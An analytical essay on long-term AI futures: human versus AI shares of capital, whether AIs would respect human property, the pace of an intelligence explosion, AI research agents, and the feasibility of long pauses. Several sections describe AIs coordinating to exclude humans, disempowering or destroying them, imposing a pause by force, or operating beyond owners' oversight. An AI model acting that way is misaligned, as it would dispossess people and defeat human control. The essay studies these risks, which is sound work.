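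The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* discusses an argument that, if larger economies grow faster, an actor with more than half of all resources who doesn't trade could take an ever larger share of output. Suppose two economies have sizes of 60 and 40, and each grows each year by a percentage equal to a tenth of its size, starting at 6% and 4%. The larger one's share rises from 60% to 69% in ten years and 86% in fifteen. No real economy could keep growing like this for long, but under such conditions an actor with a modest early lead would end up with almost all output.

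### What happens to wages

Most people now live on wages rather than capital. Kulveit and his co-authors note that about 60% of US output has gone to labor for over a century. But in standard economic models, labor's share falls toward zero if automation goes far enough. Philip Trammell examines this result in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). The usual reasoning is that if machines can do everything people do and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect nearly all the income.

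Wages need not fall for this to happen. Trammell points out that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, even though non-Italians collectively earn far more than Italians do.

He then shows how labor's share could stay high. Some goods require a human by definition, such as a concert with human performers. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods each person has and L the amount of human-made goods, and suppose that

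wellbeing = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, human-made goods can never provide more than a tenth of the wellbeing that machine-made goods can. But machines multiply and the number of human workers doesn't, so people eventually benefit more from another human-made good, such as a concert ticket, than from another machine-made one. Prices follow the benefit of one more unit, so if L stays at 1, labor receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

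Trammell nevertheless thinks the standard models are probably right about the long run. Minerals and natural beaches are limited, so human labor won't be the only scarce thing. In war, an army's value depends on the size of the enemy's, so people may never tire of buying weapons. Human performances also take up the audience's time. As other ways to spend an evening improve, people give up more enjoyment by going to a concert, so they might decline even a free ticket.

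His main reason is that inventors keep finding new things for people to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would one day earn most of the country's income, because people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts. That prediction would have been wrong because people invented new goods, such as cars and smartphones. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today as rivals kept developing new drinks.

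These are analogies, and Trammell concedes that labor itself has been the main exception to the pattern. But the concert argument against his conclusion depends on the people with money wanting to hear humans play. If AIs owned most of the capital, they might have no interest in human musicians.

Without wages, people's shares would depend on what they owned. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect nearly everything to end up with the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or their heirs, particularly those who save the most and invest for the highest long-run returns. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

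Trammell and Patel want a steep global tax on capital to limit this inequality. Such a tax could reduce humanity's total share, since a few extremely patient billionaires would keep up with AI investors better than billions of people who spent what they received. Giving everyone capital that they couldn't sell would reduce this problem if the funds holding it reinvested most of their returns.

### Human and AI owners in one economy

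Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider what happens if AIs become owners. In their model, production needs physical capital, including computers and robots, and thinking, which either humans or AIs can do. Once AIs can do every essential task, thinking becomes plentiful because software can spread to any available hardware. Hardware is then the bottleneck, and its owners receive nearly all income. The shares going to human work and AI software fall toward zero.

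Growiec and colleagues consider a scenario in which autonomous AIs keep their own earnings and buy capital. They expect humans' share of capital to vanish gradually, even though the AIs respect human property.

The model's income shares alone don't imply that the human share vanishes. If hardware earns nearly everything, a person who rents robots to AIs should get the same return as an AI that owns robots. The human share vanishes if people insist on running their machines with slower human thinking, which seems to be what Growiec and colleagues mean by a stagnant human economy beside a booming AI one. It would also vanish if AIs saved more than people.

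The early years might matter most. Growiec and colleagues note that AI software's share of income could soar temporarily before hardware becomes the bottleneck. AIs that kept this income could buy a large initial stock of capital. If humans owned the software during those years, they would start the next stage with much more capital.

### Would AIs honor human property?

All these calculations assume that legal ownership still gives people control. In a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this assumption to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz adds that societies have often seized the property of groups that were rich but otherwise powerless. Humans who owned half the economy and did none of its work would be such a group.

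Guive Assadi is more hopeful. *The case for AI property rights* proposes letting AIs own property so that they have a reason to protect the property system. An AI that helped rob humans would set a precedent, and more advanced AIs might later rob it. Assadi admits that the argument fails if AIs can easily switch to another system, such as one in which only AIs have property rights.

If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* argues that AIs could coordinate with each other and leave humans out. There is an ugly precedent in Tasmania, where British settlers took the land of the Aboriginal Tasmanians and went on respecting each other's property (discussed in Filan's 2026 interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*).

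Property rights for AIs might still prevent a war. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law would probably put humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, although both would lose heavily from the conflict. They think AIs that could make contracts and hold property would have more to gain from peace. But those rights would also let AIs accumulate capital, and Mowshowitz expects them to end up with all of it even if they never take anything from humans by force. Humanity might therefore have to accept a shrinking share of resources in return for safety.

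Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, suggests that even a selfish superintelligence might not take everything. If several superintelligences competed, people could flee from the greediest. A single one would benefit from human output, so it would tax people rather than ruin them, as a sensible autocrat does. This second argument is weak if labor's share of income falls toward zero, because the superintelligence would then have almost nothing to tax.

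People could also lose control without anyone breaking the law. Kulveit and his co-authors describe a process they call gradual disempowerment, in which companies and governments replace people with AIs because those that refuse fall behind. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need workers and taxpayers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. People might still own companies on paper, but the companies' AIs would work too fast and on too large a scale for the owners to oversee.

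Kulveit and his co-authors describe a mild and a severe version. In the mild one, people stay wealthy but lose influence over what the economy produces. In the severe one, AIs bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. The 0.0045% share calculated above fits the mild version, since humans with that share of a vast economy could be very rich. But it would not protect them in the severe one, because AIs with the other 99.9955% could outbid them for anything scarce.

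Commenters on the post *On owning galaxies* disagreed about whether existing institutions would survive. One thought AIs might faithfully follow rules approved by companies, shareholders and governments. Money could then stay valuable, partly because nobody would have time to replace the old system during the transition. Another replied that the head of an AI company might prefer ruling the universe to being a trillionaire, and would need to buy off only a few people.

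The lack of time to change the system is a fairly good reason to expect property rights to survive the first few years, but a poor reason to expect them to last 1,000 years. If the chance of a general confiscation were 0.1% a year, human property would have a 99% chance of lasting ten years but only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000.

### Who gets the stars

Nearly all the resources people will ever own are in space, and nobody owns them yet. In the Forethought essay that lists practical steps, MacAskill says the default rule may well be "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to get somewhere holds it indefinitely. This could matter long before anyone reaches another star, because almost none of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that was briefly ahead could claim most of the rest and outgrow all its rivals without fighting them.

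International law offers little guidance. The Outer Space Treaty names the Moon but groups everything else under "other celestial bodies", and lawyers disagree about which private uses of space it forbids. MacAskill suggests that new space laws include a clause making claims outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks people may have only a few years between realising that large-scale settlement is coming and seeing it happen.

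Governments could auction star systems instead of letting people race for them. This would avoid the waste of a race, but would also carry the distribution of wealth at the time of the sale into the distant future. If humans' share of capital had fallen to 27% by then, as it does after a century in the example, they could expect to buy about 27% of the stars.

Another possibility is to give everyone an equal share. With Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies and eight billion people, that would be two and a half galaxies each. Equality might not last if people could sell their shares. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* criticizes a scenario in which some people buy up other people's galaxies and differences in wealth from before AGI become permanent, though even the poorest people are rich by today's standards. The post predicts that people will become more willing to redistribute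 wealth once they can no longer get ahead by working. MacAskill raises harder questions, such as whether future generations and digital people should get shares too.

The first division of resources will be hard to change if stars are easier to defend than to attack. An attacker has to bring everything it needs across light years of space, while a defender has a whole star's energy available. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes how each star or galaxy could then govern itself without much fear of its neighbors. Nobody could effectively police wrongdoing from millions of light years away, so enforcement would have to be local.

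If resources are easier to defend than to seize, humans could hold a small share even beside much larger AI neighbors. Easy defense would also make an unjust division hard to correct later, and it would reward whoever grabbed the most at the start. If attack is easier, early claims would be much less secure, because the strongest power could take the resources later.

### How much is enough?

A small share is a disaster only if value keeps rising with resources. Bostrom's figures for biological humans imply that the accessible universe could support about 10¹⁶ times as much life as Earth alone. The table compares three ways of valuing that difference. In the first, twice the resources are twice as good. In the second, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value, so going from Earth alone to the whole accessible universe adds that amount sixteen times. In the third, value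 levels off, and it reaches half its maximum when humanity has 1,000 times Earth's resources.

| Humanity's share | Gain kept if value is proportional | Gain kept if each tenfold increase is equal | Gain kept if value levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| One in a trillion | Almost nothing | 25% | 91% |

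Ordinary human wants fit the last two columns best. Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy. He would gladly let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and neither he nor his loved ones aged or died. Even if humanity kept only one galaxy in a million, it would have about 250,000 stars for each person now alive, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy.

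Other goals fit the first column. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible can support twice as many with twice the matter. Trammell's example is a philanthropist who turns capital into happy artificial minds and never runs out of good uses for it. He thinks some people might also always want more years of life, or more ways to expand what their minds can experience.

Nesov himself cares about the share because a fixed allowance of matter eventually limits how far people can develop, and he counts trillions of years in which they could reach that limit.

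If humanity stayed about the same size, it could live on a tiny share of resources for as long as Nesov has in mind. By a rough calculation, the hydrogen in one star like the Sun, burned only as needed, could give ten billion people five times today's world energy use for more than 10²³ years, which is a hundred billion times longer than a trillion years. Nesov's argument therefore depends on people multiplying or their minds continuing to grow. People who want neither have much less reason to accept a long delay for a larger share.

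Humans would still need a secure hold on their small share. Mowshowitz grants that large fortunes can turn into political power, and humans with a millionth of all resources would depend on the goodwill of whoever had the rest, at least until the humans had a star they could defend.

How value grows with resources also affects how willing people should be to make deals. MacAskill argues that the United States should prefer a guaranteed 80% of the gains from superintelligence to an 80% chance of all of them. If value is proportional to resources, the two are equally good on average. If each tenfold increase in resources adds the same value, the guaranteed share provides 99% of the possible gain, while the gamble provides only 80% on average. A bargain between humans and AIs would have the same advantage if additional resources added little value for either side beyond some point, since that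 side could give up most of the universe and lose little of what it wants.

### If the other owners count

So far the table has treated everything that AIs own as lost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make this assumption explicit by adding AI consumption to a formula for society's total welfare:

welfare at each moment = U(human consumption) + λ × V(AI consumption)

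AI consumption here means the resources that AIs use for purposes people never intended. The weight λ given to it runs from 0 to 1. On the parasite view (λ = 0), these resources are wasted. On the successor view (λ = 1), AIs are humanity's descendants and their consumption is an inheritance, so even the collapse of human consumption is acceptable if the AIs' civilisation is good enough.

Suppose value is proportional to resources, and a resource in AI hands is worth v times as much as in human hands. If humanity's share is s, the total value is

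s + v × (1 − s)

When humanity's share falls from 50% to 0.0045%, nearly all the value is lost if v is 0, about 5% if v is 0.9, and none if v is 1. Someone who expects AIs to live well can therefore care about the very distant future and still not mind much who owns the resources. This is close to Barnett's argument about replacement.

Even if λ is set at 1, the AIs' lives might not be good, since V could be zero or negative. Christiano adds that being happy to share the future with other minds is a human preference. He sees no reason to assume that AIs will have it, so humans who gave up their share out of generosity might give it to owners who would never share with anyone else.

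## When an intelligence explosion might come and how fast it would run

The faster the economy grows, the sooner humanity could lose its share. If human capital grows by 2% a year and AI capital by 3%, the human share takes 1,000 years to fall from 50% to 0.0045%. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) argues from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If AI capital doubled every year and human capital still grew two thirds as fast, the human share would fall from 50% to 9% in ten years and to 0.0045% in about 43. Many people alive today would see the whole decline, so even someone with a fairly short horizon would have to take it into account.

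### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the inventions and politics of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would have led them to take a quite different and much riskier course.

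An intelligence explosion would do more than make the same events happen sooner, because people would still take as long as ever to think, persuade each other and vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest picturing the century at its real speed, with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

At that pace, a ten-year plan would span as much technical change as a hundred-year plan used to. There would also be less time to correct mistakes. If major laws expired after 20 years, as MacAskill proposes, a bad one could remain in force through as much change as used to take two centuries. The longest forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored covered 25 years, and the same amount of change would now take two and a half.

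### When better AI builds better AI

An intelligence explosion would probably start with software. AI companies improve their models partly by finding better algorithms and training methods. If AIs did this research, each improvement would provide more or better researchers for the next one. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so progress accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software capability.

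To see why, let k be the number of doublings of capability that researchers get each time they double the total research done so far. Each new doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/k) times as much research as the one before, but AIs that are twice as capable do the research twice as fast. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/k) / 2

If k is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If k is about 1.5, each takes 80% as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. All the later ones then fit within five years:

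12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

The table shows how much depends on k.

| Length of each doubling | k | Time for 10 doublings (1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the one before | 1.5 | 4.5 years | 4.9 years |
| Same as the one before | 1 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 125% of the one before | 0.76 | 33 years | 343 years |

The pattern would fit infinitely many doublings into 60 months, so it must break before then. It might break because software approaches its physical or mathematical limits, but those limits may be far away. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, a gap of about 17 doublings. AIs in the example would close that gap by month 59, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think software could probably get far beyond the human level.

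Experiments could slow progress sooner. The eleventh doubling of capability would have to happen in only 39 days, and training a model to test one idea might take longer than that. But even if no doubling could take less than two months, a million-fold improvement would still take only a little over six years, instead of just under five. A fixed supply of chips could slow progress more, because twice as many AI researchers would have to share the same number of experiments. If this reduced k below 1, each doubling would start to take longer than the last.

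After reviewing estimates from several kinds of software, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* also says that k could be below 1 but that there is a good chance it is higher. It describes a model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, who estimated in March 2025 that the loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one year. His estimate is much lower than the example because his model includes the limits that would eventually stop the loop.

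### Faster research without a runaway loop

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technical progress in a decade is likely even if better AI software never speeds up further software improvement. Their argument relies on how fast the number of AI researchers could grow. They estimated in 2025 that the cost of running an AI at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run AIs was growing two and a half times a year. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

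This rapid growth adds little to total research effort while AIs contribute only a small part of it. Once AIs contribute as much as people do, their growth would determine how fast the total grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade, or roughly double every year. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, with no software loop and no further growth in training runs, AI research effort still grows ten-million-fold.

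That leaves a margin of 1,000, but the allowance for experiments is a guess. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain the danger using Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI does half of the work 100 times faster, the whole process goes only twice as fast. If it does 90% of the work 100 times faster, the process goes nine times as fast, and at 99% it goes 50 times as fast. To get a century's progress in a decade, AI would have to do about 91% of the work 100 times faster.

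MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, and that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly even if medicine and particle physics stood still. They also expect AIs to learn much more from each experiment, since it would be worth putting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into its design. The second reply is more convincing, because the benefits and dangers at issue here are mostly physical, such as longer lives, new weapons and machines that can settle space. A century's worth of new mathematics would not produce these unless someone could build and test things nearly as quickly.

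### Chips, robots and factories

Two more feedback loops could relieve the shortage of equipment. AIs could design better chips, which would let more AIs run. Robots could then build the chip factories and power plants, along with more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the computing power for running AIs to grow 10,000-fold over a decade if it keeps multiplying by two and a half each year. They think the industrial loop would start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots, and then speed up as robots took over the work.

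Robots might get much cheaper as production grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. On average, the price fell about 27% each time capacity doubled.

Robot production is far from doubling every year. The research group Epoch AI found that output doubles about every three years on average. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, it can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, or 30 times current output. Reaching that limit would take about 15 years at the present average pace, or five if output doubled every year. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers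 respond to demand, so a shortage of gears is more likely to delay an industrial explosion than prevent it.

These estimates imply that software could change greatly before the physical economy does. For a few years, extremely capable AIs might exist in a world whose factories, hospitals and power stations look much as they do now.

### Why the effects might take decades

The best-known argument for gradual change is that people are slow to adopt new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's transformative effects will take decades. In a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, the early use of those products, and later changes in how everyone works. For example, a language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses one is a product. Individuals then start making simple apps with the editor, and eventually people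 may come to expect software tailored to each of them. Progress in the first stage doesn't automatically speed up the others.

Narayanan thinks self-improving AI would spread as slowly as OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, he notes that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using these models on a given day, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay he wrote with Kapoor, makes the same argument using earlier technologies, whose adoption was slow and uncertain.

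Ord told Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a superintelligence trained in a data centre might lack experience, like an astonishingly bright graduate. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but unready to run Apple, because it would not know the company's culture or have spent years earning people's trust. More copies would not help it learn from events that have not happened yet. Ord guesses that catching up with senior staff could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

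Slow adoption is a strong argument against expecting hospitals or governments to change within months, but a much weaker one against a fast software loop. The first users in that loop would be the AI companies themselves, which can use a better model to build the next one without waiting for customers to adopt it. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that most people he meets at leading AI companies now write all their code through AI systems. Firms staffed mainly by AIs could also grow without waiting for older firms to retrain their workers.

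Both sides may be right for a while, because an intelligence explosion could run for months inside a few companies while most people noticed little change. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns against treating one disappointing model, such as GPT-5, as proof of their thesis. The thesis is about how society absorbs technology, so by the same reasoning one impressive model would not disprove it.

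### AI research by AIs in 2026

AIs already do a great deal of routine AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes them as an increasingly integral part of research at leading companies, which some observers take as a sign that full automation is coming. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, according to Import AI. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model.

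None of this proves that progress as a whole has accelerated. In October, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concluded that AI was taking over some parts of the company's AI research, but that people remained involved and AI had not significantly sped up the research from end to end. Amdahl's law gives a reason to expect this, since the work that people still do limits the overall pace.

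Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic the following month. He called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The remark and the report could both be accurate. If AI research gets harder every year, help from AI might be keeping progress steady. AI that made researchers 25% more productive would be very valuable if progress would otherwise have slowed by 20%, but it would only keep progress at its old pace. The October finding is still better evidence about an explosion, because it concerns the whole research process.

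It is also hard to tell how much recent progress comes from AI's help with research and how much from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company that quadruples its spending every year should expect better models even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

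Other researchers have tested whether AI can do research on its own. Most tests set a fixed goal that a computer can score, such as doing well in a data-science competition. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests leave out choosing what to investigate and recognising when an approach has failed. A few developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers did not know who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist scored well enough to be accepted at a workshop. But conference reviewing is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a different committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

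Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. The agents had six days, $3,000 in credit to use the model, more credit for chips, and open access to the web. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions that closely resembled those the human authors had taken. But they abandoned good ideas after testing them on small or artificial data sets, and both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They left more than half of the model credit unspent. The authors gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks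 with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they found nearly all the same faults.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, acknowledge that being known for their views on self-improvement could have influenced it. Still, the faults are easy to recognise, and the agents' own AI reviewers noticed many of them. The agents failed mainly at judging whether their work was good enough and changing course when it wasn't.

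Kapoor and Narayanan think AI will speed up research on goals that a computer can check, but that this won't lead to explosive progress. The first claim is well supported. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, including training small language models more efficiently. The second claim is less certain, because making AI cheaper to run is itself such a goal, and it lets a company afford more AI researchers. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, that increase in researchers drives most of the growth in research. The increase would be much less useful if the extra researchers all gave up on their best ideas within ten hours.

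Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real and that AI tools are abruptly transforming research jobs, but that this will not lead to a fast takeoff. That fits the evidence from 2026 fairly well, although the evidence goes out of date quickly. The models that Kirgis and colleagues tested were no longer the best available by the end of the year. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

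### Forecasts and their record

In July 2026, Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He meant AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubled the pace of scientific progress. He thought self-improvement would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, but he couldn't rule out transformative AI arriving within nine months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that AIs would probably match human research effort within two decades, and might do so well within one. They based this partly on the length of the machine-learning tasks that AIs could complete, which was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, then between 2028 and 2031 AIs would become able to complete many tasks that take an expert a month. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades is for a later stage, when AI has changed how society works, so it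 doesn't necessarily conflict with an early date for the technology.

MacAskill and Moorhouse observed in 2025 that AI had improved faster than most people predicted. GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, but 18 months later the best models outscored PhD-level experts. The price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell 500-fold in less than three years. By May 2026, according to Import AI, Claude Mythos Preview had done so well on SWE-bench that the test could hardly measure further progress.

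This is a good reason to give early dates more weight, but it doesn't show how much earlier an explosion will come. Test performance is easier to measure than the ability to run a research programme, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that tests like GPQA don't show whether an AI can carry out a complex series of tasks. The six models that fell short in Epoch AI's November tests included the two that led its index of general capability.

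Ord's main advice is to take the whole range of dates seriously. He warns that uncertainty doesn't entitle people to pick whichever date suits their plans.

### What the pace changes for each position

A fast, early explosion is the hardest case for Nesov, because a wait of 1,000 years has to begin before AIs can build their successors without help. If they could do so next year, nobody would have time to arrange the wait. Holding off until there is better evidence about k would be risky, because people would get much of that evidence by letting AIs keep building their successors.

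If the explosion came in 2060 instead, humanity would get about 34 more years without having to enforce a ban. How much that helps depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. If the remaining risk fell by 1% a year, a 20% risk would drop only to about 14%, and Nesov would still have good reason to ask for a wait of centuries. If it fell by 10% a year, the risk would drop to 0.6%, and a longer wait could reduce it only slightly more.

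A late explosion would mostly be bad for people now alive. At today's death rate, about 740 million people would die before 2038 and 2.1 billion before 2060. If adoption were slow, more people would die before doctors could use new cures.

A fast explosion would bring cures sooner but would make Bostrom's plan to hurry first and pause later much harder to follow. In the 60-month example, capability doubles about six times in the first 44 months, and all the remaining doublings come in the last 16. If one developer paused for those 16 months, a less careful rival could go through almost the entire explosion. Small leads would also grow. If a rival follows the same path three months behind, the leader is 17% more capable three months after the start and nearly nine times as capable three months before the end.

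Barnett's approach works best if change is gradual, because engineers could then learn from accidents, as he hopes, and forecasts of near-term effects would remain useful for longer. But AI would also save fewer lives in its early years, so a delay would do less harm. Faster progress would make a delay more harmful but, as Grilo suggested, would also shorten the period that Barnett can forecast.

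The fourth position depends most on the date. Forethought's essay on path-dependence assumes that AGI will probably arrive within our lifetimes and cause explosive technical development. Society would then develop many of the technologies that could lock in its future, such as those that make AI-run institutions and immortal rulers possible, within years or decades. If adoption takes as long as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, society would make its choices about these technologies over a longer period, and later generations would make more of them. The technologies could still lock in an outcome eventually, but people today would have less reason to treat the next ten years as decisive.

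A later date also changes which preparations are worth starting. Ord points out that by the late 2030s the United States will have had several more elections, and nobody knows whether it will still be a close ally of Europe. He sees no point in trying to build a European alternative to American AI if transformative AI is two years away, but thinks it could be the most important project of all if transformative AI is ten years away. He would therefore have some people prepare for transformative AI to arrive next year and others for it to arrive in the 2040s.

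## Whether a delay of decades or centuries could be held

A 1,000-year wait would have to last through about forty generations, any of which could end it. If the arrangement that enforces it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 years. For even odds of lasting that long, the yearly chance of collapse would have to stay below 0.07%. Anyone who recommends such a wait has to explain who could enforce it and why enforcing it would not do more harm than good.

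### Nesov's argument from coordination

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that holding a lasting pause on AI would be strong evidence that the world could manage other existential risks too. Almost all such risks over the next 1,000 years are man-made, he says, and reducing them might be no harder than holding the pause. He therefore calls it self-defeating to oppose a long pause on the grounds that humanity might destroy itself in another way while it waits.

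How strongly a successful pause suggests that our world is well run depends on how much better a well-run world would be at holding a pause than a badly run one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that our world is well run. Suppose also that other dangers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation each year in a well-run world, and a 1 in 1,000 chance in a badly run one. Before we know anything about a pause, civilisation then has a 48% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The table shows how much a successful pause should raise that figure.

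| Chance of holding a pause if well run | Chance if badly run | Chance that our world is well run, given a pause | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 71% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 55% |

Nesov's argument works well in the first row and poorly in the second. The second may be closer to the truth, because AI is unusually easy to control at present. Unlike engineering a dangerous virus, training a leading model depends largely on three companies. Developers need thousands of specialised chips, and Harris notes that NVIDIA designs most of these and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds.

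Governments also have a mixed record with dangerous technologies. They have destroyed the chemical weapons stockpiles they declared under an international treaty, but they still keep about 12,000 nuclear warheads.

Nesov could reply that he means a lasting pause, which is indeed better evidence of competence than a newly signed treaty. People still holding the pause in 2230 would probably be handling other dangers competently too. But if governments became worse at cooperating, they might lose control of AI and engineered diseases at about the same time. The argument therefore gives some reason to think a world that kept its pause would be safe, but no reason to think the pause would last.

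Nesov thinks the first AGIs might impose a pause lasting decades. That pause wouldn't protect humanity's share, because those AGIs would already be strong enough to enforce their decision on us.

### Who could pause, and for how long

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause. A leading company could use its lead to do extra safety work, a government could impose a moratorium, or countries could agree on an international ban.

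The leading company can hold back its own model without any new laws, but this does not slow its rivals, and the delay ends when one of them catches up. Bostrom thinks any current lead is only a few months, so this kind of delay would be short.

A national moratorium can stay in force longer, but foreign developers keep working. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

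| Who pauses | How long before others catch up | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company | A few months at most | A less careful rival takes the lead |
| The United States | About six months | Work moves abroad or into secret military projects |
| The United States and China | A couple of years | Work moves to countries outside the agreement |
| Every country, with enforcement | No fixed limit | Members cheat, the ban never ends, or enforcement becomes oppressive |

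Bostrom worries that a national moratorium would exempt the armed forces. AI research would then become more secretive and more focused on weapons, and whoever controlled it might find it easier to stage a coup. An international ban with inspections could avoid this, but countries might still cheat or go to war over accusations of cheating.

He also lists ways in which merely campaigning for a pause could backfire. If campaigners warn of disaster and none comes, people may ignore them the next time. Publicity about AI's strategic importance might persuade governments to race harder. But even a failed campaign could win more money for safety research.

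### Pausing early or late

Bostrom disagrees with Scher and colleagues about when to pause AI development. Bostrom wants any pause to come late, once researchers have a finished AGI to study. He also fears that people who pause too early will decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again.

Scher and colleagues want training to stop before it produces a dangerous system. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce one, and once such a system exists, inspectors have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new models. By then there will also be more chips to track, and perhaps secret government data centres.

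Bostrom seems to have the better argument about a pause of a few months, since one company can guard one system for that long. Scher and colleagues seem more persuasive about a pause of decades, because a finished AGI could leak in that time and a thief with enough chips could run it immediately. A pause that starts after AGI is built would therefore be the hardest to prolong, even though it would teach researchers the most.

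### A ban that never ends

A short moratorium could gradually become permanent. Bostrom thinks this is most likely under a tightly enforced global ban, because AI development could not continue anywhere. He also expects officials who imposed a ban because of technical advice to lift it more readily than politicians who owe their position to a movement against AI.

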